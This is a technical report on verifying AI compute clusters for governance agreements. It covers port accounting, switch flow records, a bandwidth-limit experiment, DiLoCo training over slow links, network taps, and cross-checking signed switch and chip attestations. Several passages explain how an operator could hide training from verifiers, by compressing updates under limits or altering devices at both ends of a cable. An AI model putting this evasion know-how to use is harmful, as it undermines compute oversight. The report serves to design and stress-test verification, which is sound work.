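Inspectors can find a direct cable between servers without relying on the devices. Copper cables are easier to check than fiber because high-speed copper links work only over about 3 to 5 meters, according to nacicankaya. A copper cable that doesn't go to a switch must therefore end in the same rack or one nearby. A fiber cable may run to another room or building.

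At one minute per port, checking every cable in the cluster with 524,288 card ports would take one person about 8,700 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. Random sampling saves little of that time when inspectors are looking for only a few cables. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of two unreported cables, they would have to check more than three quarters of the ports. Port accounting can make inspections practical by showing inspectors where to look.

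Inspectors could also concentrate on the cables that enter or leave a room or building. Data often enter and leave a data center through a small number of fibers, so inspectors could trace every one. They could also trace any cables between two halls that the operator says are separate. This might reveal a connection between clusters in different halls without anyone checking individual servers. It wouldn't reveal a connection between clusters in the same room or show how many chips shared a pod.

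An inspection shows only what was connected at the time, and moving a cable can take less than a minute. Inspectors would have to return without warning or rely on other evidence that the cables had stayed in place.

### How fast an improvised connection can be

One argument for attesting only the main fabric is that any other route between the chips would be too slow for training. This is often true of a single management port. At 1 gigabit per second, sending the 200 gigabytes of gradients in the example would take about 27 minutes. At 10 gigabits per second, it would take 160 seconds, still much longer than the 10 seconds of computation in each step.

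But an operator may have many such ports. If each of the 32 servers has one 10-gigabit port, together they can carry 320 gigabits per second and send the gradients in 5 seconds, so the verifier has to consider the total speed of all the ports leading to the same place. Training methods that exchange data less often make slow connections even more useful.

The data may also have to go through a server's main processor, which is slower, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest slowing this route further to discourage its use. But some newer hardware avoids the main processor. Gupta and Mugazambi explain that Google's TPU 8t can move data directly between its memory and a network card, and between its memory and storage. Google added these features to speed up legitimate work, but they also weaken the argument that routes outside the main fabric are necessarily slow.

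Another disadvantage of networks without packet switches is that data often have to pass through several other chips, using bandwidth that those chips could have used for their own data. This affects training less than most other work, because each chip mainly exchanges data with a fixed group of others and a simple ring is often enough. In simulations by Amir and colleagues, networks of small optical switches performed about as well as an ideal packet-switched network for five of the six language models tested, but were slower for the sixth, Qwen-2. An improvised set of cables would probably do worse than these carefully designed networks, but the result shows that training without packet switches can be practical.

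A verifier could instead require the extra networks to be slow. nacicankaya estimates that 256 H100-class GPUs serving a chatbot would produce less than 1 gigabit per second of traffic to the outside world, including the formatting around each piece of text. A cap far below 400 gigabits per second would therefore be ample for this kind of service. Storage is harder to restrict because operators need to load large models and training data quickly.

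### Evidence from servers, cards and chips

Most of these methods require information from the devices that fabric attestation was supposed to let the verifier ignore. Port accounting, for example, needs a reliable list of the ports in every server. Unless an inspector opens the servers and counts the ports, each server has to supply its own list.

A server's main processor could do this, since it can detect the server's own network ports. In the example above, 32 signed lists from the servers would provide the first column of the table, the switches would provide the second, and the verifier could compare the two. However, an operator who controlled a server's software could make it leave a card off its list, so the server would also need to attest that it was running software the verifier had approved.

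The network cards could sign reports too. If a card signs a report but doesn't appear on any switch's list, either it has no working connection or its cable leads somewhere unknown. NVIDIA's existing card attestation is enough for this comparison. But each server in the example has nine cards, so the verifier would collect 288 card reports, compared with 256 for attesting every GPU. An undeclared card, like an undeclared GPU, also wouldn't send a report.

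Chips could go further and refuse to use any connection that the verifier hadn't approved. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all data sent between AI chips and controlling who receives the keys. Two chips without matching keys couldn't work together, whether they were connected through an attesting switch, an unknown switch or no switch. They note that the H100 can encrypt data sent to the main processor but would probably need additional hardware to encrypt its NVLink traffic, which the newer B200 can already encrypt. The verifier would still need a secure way to decide which chips received keys. As a weaker alternative, they propose that chips occasionally request proof of each other's identities.

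For a TPU pod, the verifier has few alternatives to evidence from the chips. Each TPU 8t has six links to other chips, none of which leads to a packet switch, so accounting for every link in a full pod would mean matching 57,600 link ends. In pods with optical switches, signed records from those switches could cover the links between racks, but not the copper links inside them.

Google's new TPU 8tx may be a step toward suitable chips. According to Dotson (2026), in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*, it shares the 8t's architecture and adds a secure enclave, a protected area of the hardware that isolates sensitive data and model weights. Google designed it for customers who want to run models confidentially. If the enclave could also sign a list of the chip's six neighbors, a verifier could map the whole torus, but would need up to 9,600 signed lists.

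## What switch data reveal about the computation

A map of the fabric shows which chips could work together, while traffic records can show which ones do, and often whether they are training a model or serving users. The records don't show how much arithmetic the chips perform, and a computation that stays inside one server or rack barely appears in them.

### What switches record

Every switch port counts the bytes and packets it sends and receives. An operator who reads these counters regularly knows the average load on each link, but not which chips sent the data or where it went. To find out, operators have their switches copy packets, or parts of them, to a separate server, which groups them into flows. A flow record typically contains the source and destination addresses, start time, duration, size and switches involved (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, *LLMPrism*, 2025). In an eight-plane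 network, a verifier has to add up the records of eight leaf switches for each GPU.

A verifier can't determine the model, the training data or the number of operations from the counters and flow records. Suppose two developers each train a model with 100 billion parameters, and one of them uses four times as much text in every step. A gradient has one value per parameter regardless of the amount of text, so both clusters exchange the same amount of data per step. Steps with more text take longer, but a verifier who sees a long gap between exchanges can't tell whether the chips were computing or idle. The verifier can only calculate an upper limit on the number of operations, by assuming the chips ran at their peak speed throughout.

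Data from scale-out switches also exclude traffic that stays inside a server, or inside a rack whose chips share a scale-up network. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design by Lucid Computing, a company that develops verification technology, assumes that a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs can perform 2.88 × 10¹⁷ operations per second in training. At that rate, one rack would reach the proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about 40 days. During that time, the scale-out switches might carry only the rack's training data and an occasional saved copy of the model.

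### Identifying jobs from their traffic

Training traffic follows a regular cycle. AMD describes GPUs that all send data at once at full speed, for example 400 gigabits per second, then go back to computing, and repeat this at every step.

Jiang and colleagues, who work at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei's cloud business, use this rhythm to diagnose slow training jobs. A cloud provider knows which servers a customer rents but not what the customer runs on them. Their system, LLMPrism, works it out from flow records:

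1. It puts two GPUs in the same group if they exchange data within a short period, such as one minute. If A communicates with B and B with C, all three are in one group.
2. It merges groups that use exactly the same servers, because GPUs in one server can work together without sending anything through a switch. This step requires the provider's own list of which GPUs are in which server.
3. It classifies each pair of communicating GPUs. In pipeline parallelism, successive GPUs hold successive layers of the model and pass on small amounts of data in flows of equal size. In data parallelism, GPUs exchange gradients at the end of a step in large flows of varying size.
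4. It corrects mistakes. If A and B exchange gradients, and so do B and C, then A and C must belong to the same data-parallel group.
5. It takes the end of each burst of gradients as the end of a step, which gives a timeline for every GPU.

On a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, LLMPrism found 19 training jobs, which the users confirmed. Jiang and colleagues also tested it on five 1,024-GPU jobs whose settings they knew. With one minute of data, it classified every pair correctly, compared with 96 percent without the correction step. They also compared LLMPrism's timeline of another 1,024-GPU job with logs from the training software and found an error of no more than 0.3 percent. The system had been running on a commercial platform since October 2024.

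These results suggest that a verifier could measure the size of a training job, which a map of the cables doesn't show. But the customers in these tests had no reason to hide anything. An operator could make two jobs look like one by sending a few packets between them. To make one job look like two, the operator would have to keep its halves from communicating while the verifier collected data. With ordinary training methods that would stop the job, but newer methods can run for much longer than a minute without communication.

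### Why training sends more data than inference

Groups of chips that train copies of the same model have to combine their gradients after every step. In inference, which means using a finished model to answer requests, each copy receives its own requests and doesn't need to communicate with the others. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, on groups of 72 GPUs:

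- In training, a gradient with two bytes per parameter takes up 1.342 terabytes. Each group sends and receives that much in every step. If a step takes 10 seconds, this comes to about 268 gigabytes per second, counting both directions.
- In inference, each GPU processes about 10,000 tokens per second. A token is a word or part of a word, and two bytes are enough to encode one. The group therefore needs 72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes, or about 1.4 megabytes per second.

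Training needs roughly 190,000 times as much bandwidth. The figures are approximate, but even if they were off by a factor of 100, the gap would still be large.

The comparison applies only between groups of chips that each hold a complete copy of the model. Within a group, inference can also produce heavy traffic. DeepSeek, for example, has spread one copy of its model across 18 eight-GPU servers to generate text, and those servers constantly exchange intermediate results. A verifier who measured traffic at each server might mistake this for training, so the verifier should measure at the boundary of the whole group, or pod. Cankaya's working paper for MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, suggests pods of a few hundred chips for inference.

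This difference in traffic is also why a bandwidth limit could restrict how operators use their chips. If each pod has enough bandwidth for requests and answers but far too little for gradients, the operator can serve users but can't combine the pods for ordinary training. The "fixed set" that O'Gara and colleagues describe relies on the same idea.

### The 2026 bandwidth experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested such a limit in July 2026 on two rented servers, each with two Nvidia A100 GPUs. A single 100-gigabit Ethernet link joined the servers. They ran three kinds of work:

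- **Ordinary training.** They trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, for 400 steps on a standard collection of web text. They also trained a smaller Mixtral model, in which only part of the network processes each token. Both runs used all four GPUs and exchanged data between the servers at every step.
- **Inference.** They used Llama 2 70B to answer text requests, Stable Diffusion XL to generate images and a model called Wan2.2 to generate five-second videos.
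- **Low-communication training.** They trained Llama 3.1 8B again with DiLoCo, a method in which each server trains its own copy for many steps before combining the results. The servers communicated once every 500 steps.

A small program on each server counted the bytes and packets that it sent and received.

| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB/s, averaged over time |
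| DiLoCo training | Mostly none, with bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| Text inference | About 10 kB/s |

Video generation also stayed below 1 megabyte per second, with longer pauses than image generation because each video took more computation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin therefore proposed a limit of 1 megabyte per second for this setup.

DiLoCo reduced the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts were still far above the limit and triggered the alert. A hard limit would also have slowed the run severely, because sending 100 gigabytes at 1 megabyte per second takes about 28 hours. The ordinary run could send its 10 terabytes in about an hour and a half at 2 gigabytes per second.

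The counters ran on the servers' operating systems, which an operator controls. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version "trivially spoofable" because an operator could change the program or its results. The experiment therefore shows that the two kinds of work look different, but it doesn't show that a verifier could trust the readings. A signed counter on the switch at the other end of the cable would be harder to falsify, but today switches can sign reports only on firmware and settings, not on traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also mention a parallel prototype by the engineering firm Amodo, which limits bandwidth with network cards that have their own processors.

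The test was also very small. Each model fit on one or two GPUs, whereas companies often use dozens of GPUs for one copy of a model. The servers handled few requests, with text and image requests arriving once every two seconds, so twice as many image requests might have exceeded the limit. The program counted traffic only on the main Ethernet port and inside the servers, not on the management network.

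It also recorded readings only every 15 seconds, so it could miss a brief burst between two of them. A second alert covered this by adding up the bytes and triggering when the total passed 2 gigabytes in an hour. At full speed, the link would carry that much in less than a fifth of a second.

Some training methods may not produce the expected traffic. Reinforcement learning, which companies use to improve a model's reasoning and other skills, consists largely of generating answers and then training on them, so most of its traffic may look like inference. LoRA trains a small set of added values and leaves the original model unchanged. If it added 80 million values to a model with 8 billion parameters, the servers would exchange 160 megabytes at a time instead of 16 gigabytes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested neither method and say that a limit might not stop either one.

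### Training over slow links

DiLoCo is the best-known method for training one model in several places with little communication. Each group of chips, called a worker, trains its own copy of the model on different data for a set number of steps. It then calculates how much each parameter has changed since the last exchange. The workers average these changes, use the average to update the shared model, and start again from the updated model.

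With 500 steps between exchanges, the total traffic falls by a factor of 500, but each exchange still produces a large burst. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times while training continues. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) explains that this reduces the peak bandwidth as well as the total. Staggering the exchanges also removes much of the pattern that identified DiLoCo in the July test.

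If a worker spreads its exchanges evenly, the average traffic in each direction is

parameters × bits per value ÷ (8 × steps between exchanges × seconds per step) bytes per second.

For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 and 10-second steps, this gives:

| Steps between exchanges | Bits per value | Average traffic each way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 134,000 MB/s |
| 500 | 16 | 268 MB/s |
| 500 | 4 | 67 MB/s |
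| 500 | 1 | 17 MB/s |

A limit of 1 megabyte per second would still be effective. A worker sending 4 bits per value would have to train for about 33,500 steps, or nearly four days, between exchanges. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that longer gaps let the copies of the model drift apart, which makes their average a worse guide to how the model should change.

Smaller models are easier to hide. With the same step time, 500 steps between exchanges and 4 bits per value, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 0.8 megabytes per second. That rate is below the proposed limit, but it adds up to 2.9 gigabytes an hour, which would trigger the second alert. With 1 bit per value, the traffic would stay below both thresholds. The July test caught a basic version of DiLoCo, but a more careful operator might have escaped detection.

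It is still uncertain how few bits per value are enough for training. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated training over long-distance optical fiber. In a tiny network of 22,000 parameters, trained until it stopped improving, using 5 bits per value increased the final error by about 0.4 percent, and using 4 bits increased it by 1.8 percent. A language model with 70 million parameters tolerated 1 bit in early training, but the tiny network did not, and Reddy concludes only that the requirement is between 1 and 5 bits. Both models are thousands of times smaller than the ones a verifier would worry about. Missing 2 percent of the exchanges made little difference to the tiny network, which suggests that brief interruptions wouldn't prevent this kind of training.

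Developers also have reasons to reduce communication that are unrelated to avoiding limits. In ordinary training, one failed chip can stop the whole run. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo divides the chips into independent groups that send fragments of the model to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived without waiting for every group. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, eight independent groups did useful work 80 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for a single synchronized group, even though the single group could continue without its failed parts. In tests on thousands of real chips, models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo performed about as well as models trained in the usual way.

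*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) goes further by letting the copies differ slightly instead of synchronizing them exactly, so that workers spend less time waiting for data. If such methods become common, training traffic will look less like the simultaneous bursts that LLMPrism detects. With 10-second steps, basic DiLoCo would communicate once every 83 minutes, so in a one-minute sample, a single training run would usually look like several unrelated jobs. The verifier would need to compare traffic totals over hours or days.

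### Choosing a limit

The limit also has to leave enough bandwidth for inference, and estimates of how much that is vary widely:

| Estimate | GPUs | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2 bytes per token | 72 | 1.4 MB/s |
| Lucid Computing, text requests with overhead | 72 | 5 to 6 MB/s incoming |
| Lucid Computing, many images in the requests | 72 | 30 to 60 MB/s incoming |
| nacicankaya, 250 bytes per token | 256 | 96 MB/s outgoing |

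Much of the variation comes from the packaging around each token. In an earlier study of network taps, published under the name nacicankaya, Cankaya assumes that the server sends every token in its own message, with a label, a timestamp and other details. An operator could reduce the traffic by adding this packaging outside the pod.

Even the lowest estimate is above the July test's limit of 1 megabyte per second, so that limit can't apply unchanged to a busy 72-GPU rack. The test used two GPUs per server. At the same rate per GPU, the limit for a rack would be 36 megabytes per second, which is enough to train the DeepSeek-sized model in the previous table with 1 bit per value.

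Loading a model is another problem, because DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 671 gigabytes in 8-bit form and would take almost eight days to load at 1 megabyte per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts or having a trusted server check the model before sending it to the chips. They point out that loading sends data in only one direction, while training sends it both ways. A strict limit on outgoing traffic would therefore be less disruptive than one on incoming traffic.

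Lucid Computing proposes a much looser limit of 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) per second for each 72-GPU rack, combined with a router that sends every request to a randomly chosen rack. The design is meant to prevent the training of a model with 60 trillion parameters, about ten times the size the company estimates for current leading models. It calculates that training such a model requires at least 480 terabytes of memory, while a rack's GPUs have 13.5 terabytes. An operator would have to split the model across dozens of racks, and at every step the racks would need to exchange intermediate results over slow links, through a router that usually sent them to the wrong rack. Lucid Computing estimates that this would make training at least 350 times slower. The company produced the detailed calculations with an AI research tool, and nobody has tested the design.

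The estimate doesn't apply to smaller models. Assuming 8 bytes per parameter, as Lucid Computing does, training a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 takes about 5.4 terabytes, which fits in one rack. Several racks could train together with DiLoCo, using 67 megabytes per second at 4 bits per value, about half of what the limit allows. The random router would hardly matter, because every rack needs the same averaged update. Lucid Computing says its design would prevent racks from working together efficiently, though it isn't meant to stop training within one rack. These figures suggest that the bandwidth limit wouldn't prevent racks from training together efficiently with DiLoCo. The operator would still have to get the updates past the design's other restrictions, which allow a rack to exchange only requests and answers.

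### What activity counters on the chips would add

GPUs have their own counters, which record how busy the arithmetic units are, how much data moves to and from memory, and how many bytes cross each NVLink or PCIe connection. PCIe is the standard link between the components of a server. Operators use these counters to find out why a job is slow.

For a verifier, the most valuable measurement is how much arithmetic the chips performed. Suppose switch records show that 1,000 H100s worked on one job for 20 days. At their 16-bit peak rate, they could have performed 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, more than the proposed ceiling. But if the chips' counters show they averaged 30 percent of that rate, the total is about 5 × 10²³, and the operator has complied. Counters would also reveal the rack that trained for 40 days without using the scale-out network.

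The July experiment shows another advantage of chip counters. During the DiLoCo run, the two GPUs in each server exchanged data over PCIe at every step, even while the link between the servers was quiet. Chip counters can record this traffic, but switches can't. The traffic doesn't prove that the GPUs are training, though, since a model that runs on two GPUs also produces such traffic during inference.

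Comparing arithmetic with memory use can also help distinguish training from text generation. To generate text, a GPU has to read the model from memory again for each new token, so memory speed usually limits how fast it runs. Training uses the arithmetic units more heavily, but so does reading a long prompt, so a server that processes long documents may resemble one that trains. Sarbakysh and Moskvin refer to separate research on classifying work from this kind of data but didn't try it themselves.

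Counters on the chips have the same weakness as the program in the July test if the operator's software reads them and passes them on. To avoid this, the chip would have to sign them, and Nvidia's current attestation claims don't include them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) mentions proposals to build a memory traffic monitor into the memory attached to each chip, but existing chips have no such monitor. The verifier also couldn't read counters on an undeclared chip, though that chip's traffic might still appear on a switch.

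### Network taps

A verifier cannot determine what the data are from counters on switches or chips. A megabyte of answers to users and a megabyte of compressed model updates look the same. Totals are enough for some rules, but Cankaya considers them inadequate for an agreement that permits only approved models or forbids certain uses, because an approved model produces about the same traffic whatever people use it for.

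Network taps address this by capturing the content. Cankaya and colleagues propose placing them on every link between a data center and the outside world. The process goes like this:

1. The tap copies the data passing through the link and computes hashes of them.
2. It sends the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the original data, and an optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends out, so the operator can check that the tap doesn't leak secrets.
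3. Later, the verifier chooses some of the hashes at random. The operator has to provide the matching data to a secure group of computers inside the data center.
4. Those computers check the data against the hashes, repeat the computation that the operator says took place, and tell the verifier only whether everything matched.

If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one.

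nacicankaya compares several places for taps:

| Location | What the tap captures | Estimated cost, as a share of the data center |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the outside world | Requests, answers, logins and files | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network | Training data, models being loaded and saved copies | 0.3 to 0.5% |
| Optical links of the compute fabric | Random samples of gradients and intermediate results | 0.2 to 1.5% |

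Taps on the outside links are cheap because those links carry little traffic. For a data center with 200,000 GPUs, nacicankaya estimates that inference would produce about 600 gigabits per second. Equipment that could handle 100 times that much, to leave room for other traffic, would cost $885,000, or about 0.01 percent of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1. The $885,000 covers materials but not development, installation or the computers that check the data.

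These taps make it hard to bring a secretly trained model out of the building without leaving a record, but they don't directly prevent the training. An operator might hide information in the timing of messages or in unused parts of them, so the proposed device rewrites or delays traffic to remove such signals. nacicankaya roughly estimates that 100 bits per second might still get through, but nobody has measured this in a real data center. At that speed, a 16-gigabyte model would take 40 years to send out, but a short answer from it would take seconds.

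The compute fabric carries too much data to record in full. nacicankaya suggests putting splitters on all the optical links that leave a 256-GPU unit and using an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen splitter at a time to a processor. This would capture about 0.01 percent of the traffic for around $25,000 per unit, or 0.2 percent of the unit's $12 million price. A small sample can be useful because a piece of a gradient depends on both the model and the training data, so the verifier can compare it with the operator's declared training run.

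The cost rises as the taps move closer to the chips. Some older optical links can't spare the light that a splitter takes, so the operator would have to replace the parts at both ends. For storage, replacing them would raise the estimate to between 0.6 and 0.8 percent. nacicankaya expects the links between leaf and spine switches to be the lowest practical level for taps in most data centers. Taps there miss data that a leaf switch passes directly between its own servers.

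Copper links inside racks are the hardest to tap. A splitter can divide light between two fibers without any electronics, but a copper tap has to receive the electrical signal, convert it into digital data and send it on again. nacicankaya considers two ways of doing this:

- The switch manufacturer could add an output to chips such as the NVSwitch that copies some of the data passing through. This wouldn't slow the traffic, but nobody except the manufacturer could make the change.
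- Another company could build a tap into a retimer, a small device that cleans up and repeats the signal on a copper link. This would add at least 60 billionths of a second at every retimer, and existing retimers have no output for the copied data.

Either option would take at least a year before manufacturing could begin. If the chips encrypt their NVLink traffic and the keys stay inside protected hardware, neither the operator nor the verifier can read what a tap captures.

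## Checking switch reports against chip reports

A verifier who collects signed reports from both switches and chips gets a description of each connection between them from both ends, and can check whether the two descriptions match. NVIDIA already does this inside one kind of server. Doing it for a whole cluster is harder, mainly because GPUs don't connect directly to the scale-out switches.

### NVIDIA's check of an eight-GPU server

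An H100 server contains eight GPUs and four NVSwitches. A customer who rents the whole server in protected PCIe mode can run a program called the PPCIE verifier before using it. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes the process:

1. The user starts the program and chooses whether to check the evidence locally or send it to NVIDIA's attestation service.
2. The program counts the GPUs and NVSwitches.
3. It confirms that every device has the right settings for confidential computing.
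4. It collects a signed report from each GPU and has the chosen verifier check them.
5. If the GPUs pass, it does the same for the NVSwitches.
6. If the switches pass, it performs a topology check to make sure that the devices are connected as expected.
7. It sets the GPUs to a "ready" state and displays the results.

The customer needs to know about the switches because Protected PCIe mode trusts NVLink, and the GPUs exchange unencrypted data over it. According to NVIDIA's *Protected PCIE Verifier (1.x version)*, confidential computing normally treats NVLink and the NVSwitches as untrusted, so a GPU has to encrypt data before sending them to another GPU. This slows some work down. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, on NVIDIA's developer forum, calls the mode an explicit tradeoff between performance and security. It acknowledges that a physical attacker could read the data,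 though they would probably need a rare NVLink analyzer and would have to modify the circuit board.

The topology check is easy because it has only one correct result. NVIDIA (2025) supports the mode only on air-cooled servers in which one virtual machine has all eight GPUs and all four switches. A verifier of a large cluster has no single correct result to check against and can only compare the reports with each other and with the operator's cabling plan.

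The sample run in NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* generates one random number for the GPUs and another for the switches, so the two sets of reports describe slightly different moments. This does little harm in a server whose GPUs and switches are on one board, but an operator could change a cluster's cabling between the two rounds. A cluster verifier should send the same number to every device at once and reject any reply that arrives after a short deadline. Without the deadline, the operator could change the cabling after some devices had replied and before others did.

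An outside verifier would also need to do the checking itself. The program runs with administrator privileges on the server, gets information about the GPUs from their driver and can load saved reports from a file. An operator could therefore replace the program or show the verifier a table of successful results from another day. The driver refuses work until someone sets the "ready" state, but NVIDIA lets users set it by hand, so it doesn't prevent this.

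### Matching the identifiers

The newest version of NVIDIA's attestation claims contains three fields about NVLink connections. NVIDIA calls the identifiers in them PDIs, for "physical data interface."

| Field | Source | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| x-nvidia-switch-pdi | NVSwitch report | The switch's own identifier |
| x-nvidia-switch-gpu-pdis | NVSwitch report | Identifiers for the attached GPUs |
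| x-nvidia-gpu-switch-pdis | GPU report | Identifiers for the attached switches |

All three are optional. In NVIDIA's published code, the verifier reads the list of switches from the GPU's attestation report, so the list doesn't depend on the server's operating system for information about the connections.

Each of the eight GPUs in an H100 server connects to all four switches, which makes 32 GPU-switch pairs. If every device supplies a complete list, each pair appears twice, making 64 entries. A verifier can match a GPU's entries to switches directly, because each switch reports its own PDI. Matching a switch's entries to GPUs is less certain, because NVIDIA lists no field for the GPU's own PDI. The GPU claims do include a general device identifier, but the verifier would need to know that the switches use the same identifier for GPUs.

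Counting can make up for some of this. Suppose the GPUs' reports are correct and all eight list switch 1. Then at least eight GPUs are attached to switch 1. If the switch's own complete list has exactly eight entries, the verifier can rule out a ninth GPU even if it can't tell which entry belongs to which GPU. NVIDIA hasn't explained which of these comparisons its topology check makes, saying only that the check confirms the devices are "securely connected in the expected configuration."

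### Newer servers and racks

Protected PCIe mode works only with Hopper GPUs. The eight-GPU B200 and B300 servers use NVIDIA's NVLink encryption instead. According to a reply in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, protected PCIe mode lacks this encryption, and Blackwell chips have dedicated hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at nearly full speed. A user later confirmed in the same thread that NVLink encryption worked on eight-GPU B200 systems.

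NVIDIA's code distinguishes three modes: one GPU per virtual machine, protected PCIe, and a newer multi-GPU mode. Attestation fails if some GPUs are in the single-GPU mode and others are in the multi-GPU mode. Google Cloud has a separate evidence format for each of these modes, and its format for Hopper servers lists GPU reports and switch reports separately.

Encryption helps customers because a switch that carries only encrypted data can't read it, so they have less reason to ask the switch for evidence. But a verifier who wants to know the size of a cluster may lose the switch's description of each link, which could be checked against the chips' reports. NVIDIA documents the topology check only for Hopper servers. The documented reports from switches in its GB200 and Vera Rubin racks don't include lists of neighbors.

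### When the two ends disagree

Suppose manufacturers made switches and chips that could all sign complete lists of their neighbors in reply to the same random number. A report is false if it omits a real link or includes one that doesn't exist. The verifier can then compare the reports for every possible link between a known switch and a known chip:

| Switch lists the link | Chip lists the link | If at least one report is true | If both may be false |
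|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The link exists | The operator may have invented the link |
| Yes | No | The chip omitted a real link, or the switch invented one | Same |
| No | Yes | The switch omitted a real link, or the chip invented one | Same |
| No | No | There is no link | There may be a hidden link |

If at most one end of a link gives a false report, the verifier can trust matching reports, because at least one of them must be true. When the reports disagree, exactly one is false, but the verifier can't tell which. Under a rule that limits cluster size, the safe choice is to count the disputed link as real until someone inspects the port.

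If only the chip lists a link between it and the switch, the operator may have altered the switch to keep the chip off the network map. If only the switch lists the link, the operator may have altered the chip for the same reason. The switch's port may instead lead to hidden equipment, and the operator may have altered the switch's report to name a harmless neighbor.

If the operator alters the devices at both ends of a cable, the verifier receives the same data as it would if there were no cable, so no analysis of the two reports can reveal the cable. The same is true if the verifier doesn't know about either device, since it challenges neither. Finding the cable then requires other evidence, such as an inspection or purchase records.

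Two altered devices can also report a link that doesn't exist. Suppose a port on a chip and a port on a switch both lead to a hidden cluster. If each device lists the other as its neighbor, their reports agree and both ports appear to be explained, so port accounting wouldn't detect the hidden connections either.

### An example with two switches

An operator has four servers with eight GPUs each. Servers A and B connect to switch 1, and servers C and D connect to switch 2. The operator says these are two separate clusters of 16 GPUs, but a second cable runs from server B to switch 2, so all 32 GPUs can work together.

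| Report from | All reports true | Switch 2 altered | Switch 2 and server B altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch 1 | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| Switch 2 | B, C, D | C, D | C, D |
| Server A | Switch 1 | Switch 1 | Switch 1 |
| Server B | Switches 1 and 2 | Switches 1 and 2 | Switch 1 |
| Server C | Switch 2 | Switch 2 | Switch 2 |
| Server D | Switch 2 | Switch 2 | Switch 2 |
| What the verifier concludes | One cluster of 32 GPUs | One disputed link, and possibly 32 GPUs | Two clusters of 16 GPUs |

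If the operator alters only switch 2, server B's report still includes the second cable, and an inspector can go to that port and follow the cable. If the operator alters server B too, all six reports agree and the verifier gets the wrong answer.

Several disagreements together can show which device is at fault. Suppose switch 2's report omits server D as well as server B, but both servers' reports still list switch 2. If only one device is giving a false report, it must be switch 2, because neither server could have caused both disagreements.

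The same reasoning works for larger networks. Every disputed link has a false report from at least one end, so the minimum number of devices giving false reports is the size of the smallest group that includes at least one end of every disputed link. If the verifier is confident that no more than k devices are giving false reports, then any device that has disputes with more than k neighbors must be one of them, because otherwise all of those neighbors would be giving false reports.

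In the eight-plane MRC network, an operator could hide 256 GPUs from the switches' map by altering the eight leaf switches that serve them. If the GPUs' network cards still signed accurate lists, the verifier would find 2,048 disputed links, 256 at each altered leaf switch. To avoid these disputes, the operator would have to alter the 256 cards too.

This helps inspectors because they can sample whichever kind of device gives them better odds. Leaf switches are the better choice for finding 16 hidden GPUs that use all eight planes. Cards are better for finding 256 that use only one plane, because inspectors would need to check 1,524 cards to have a 95 percent chance of finding an altered one, compared with 3,892 leaf switches. The advantage disappears if the hidden GPUs use cards that the verifier doesn't know about. Those cards wouldn't send any reports, so the operator would only have to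 alter the switches.

### How many reports a verifier needs

More sources of evidence about a link make it possible to tolerate more false reports. If up to k reports about the link may be false, the verifier needs

- k + 1 reports to be sure that at least one is true, so that unanimous reports are correct
- 2k + 1 reports to be sure that the majority is correct.

An ordinary cable has two ends and therefore two reports. These are enough to detect that one report is false, but not to tell which one. Identifying the false one takes a third report, and tolerating two false reports takes five in total.

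The extra reports have to come from something that can observe the link, so more honest switches elsewhere in the building wouldn't help. An inspector who looks at the cable can supply the third report, as can an optical switch or network tap on the path, and sometimes another server. In the example, server B could send a random number to server C through the disputed port. If C returned a signed copy, and the verifier trusted C, that would confirm a path between them. If no reply came, the verifier would learn little, because switch 2 might have blocked the test and let other traffic through.

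These formulas count false reports but don't measure how hard those reports are to produce. An operator who finds one flaw in the software that all network cards share might be able to falsify thousands of reports with a single update.

### From the GPU to the switch port

A GPU can list its NVSwitches because it connects to them directly. On the scale-out network, the device at the other end of the leaf switch's cable is a network card. The GPU sends data to the card over PCIe and has no direct information about which leaf the card uses. A verifier therefore has to combine four pieces of evidence:

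- the GPU's report, which identifies the GPU
- a report from the server on which GPUs and cards it contains and how PCIe connects them
- the card's report, which identifies the leaf switch at the other end of its cable
- the leaf switch's report, which identifies the card on each port.

Without the server's report, an operator could combine evidence from different machines. Suppose an operator has two eight-GPU servers but declares only one. It sends reports to the verifier from the eight GPUs in the first server and the eight network cards in the second. The leaf switches' reports show that the cards are connected, and the number of GPUs matches the number of cards. The second server's eight GPUs, which use those cards, don't appear in any report.

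Operators already have software for parts of this matching. The Linux program *rdma topo* uses the operating system's device information to group each GPU with its network card and the PCIe switches they share. NVIDIA's *Networking IBUtils2 Utility Documentation* describes a tool for networks in which each leaf switch connects to the card in the same position in every server. The tool checks that all the cards on a leaf have the same PCIe address in their servers. Both programs help honest operators find mistakes, but they depend on data from servers that the operator controls.

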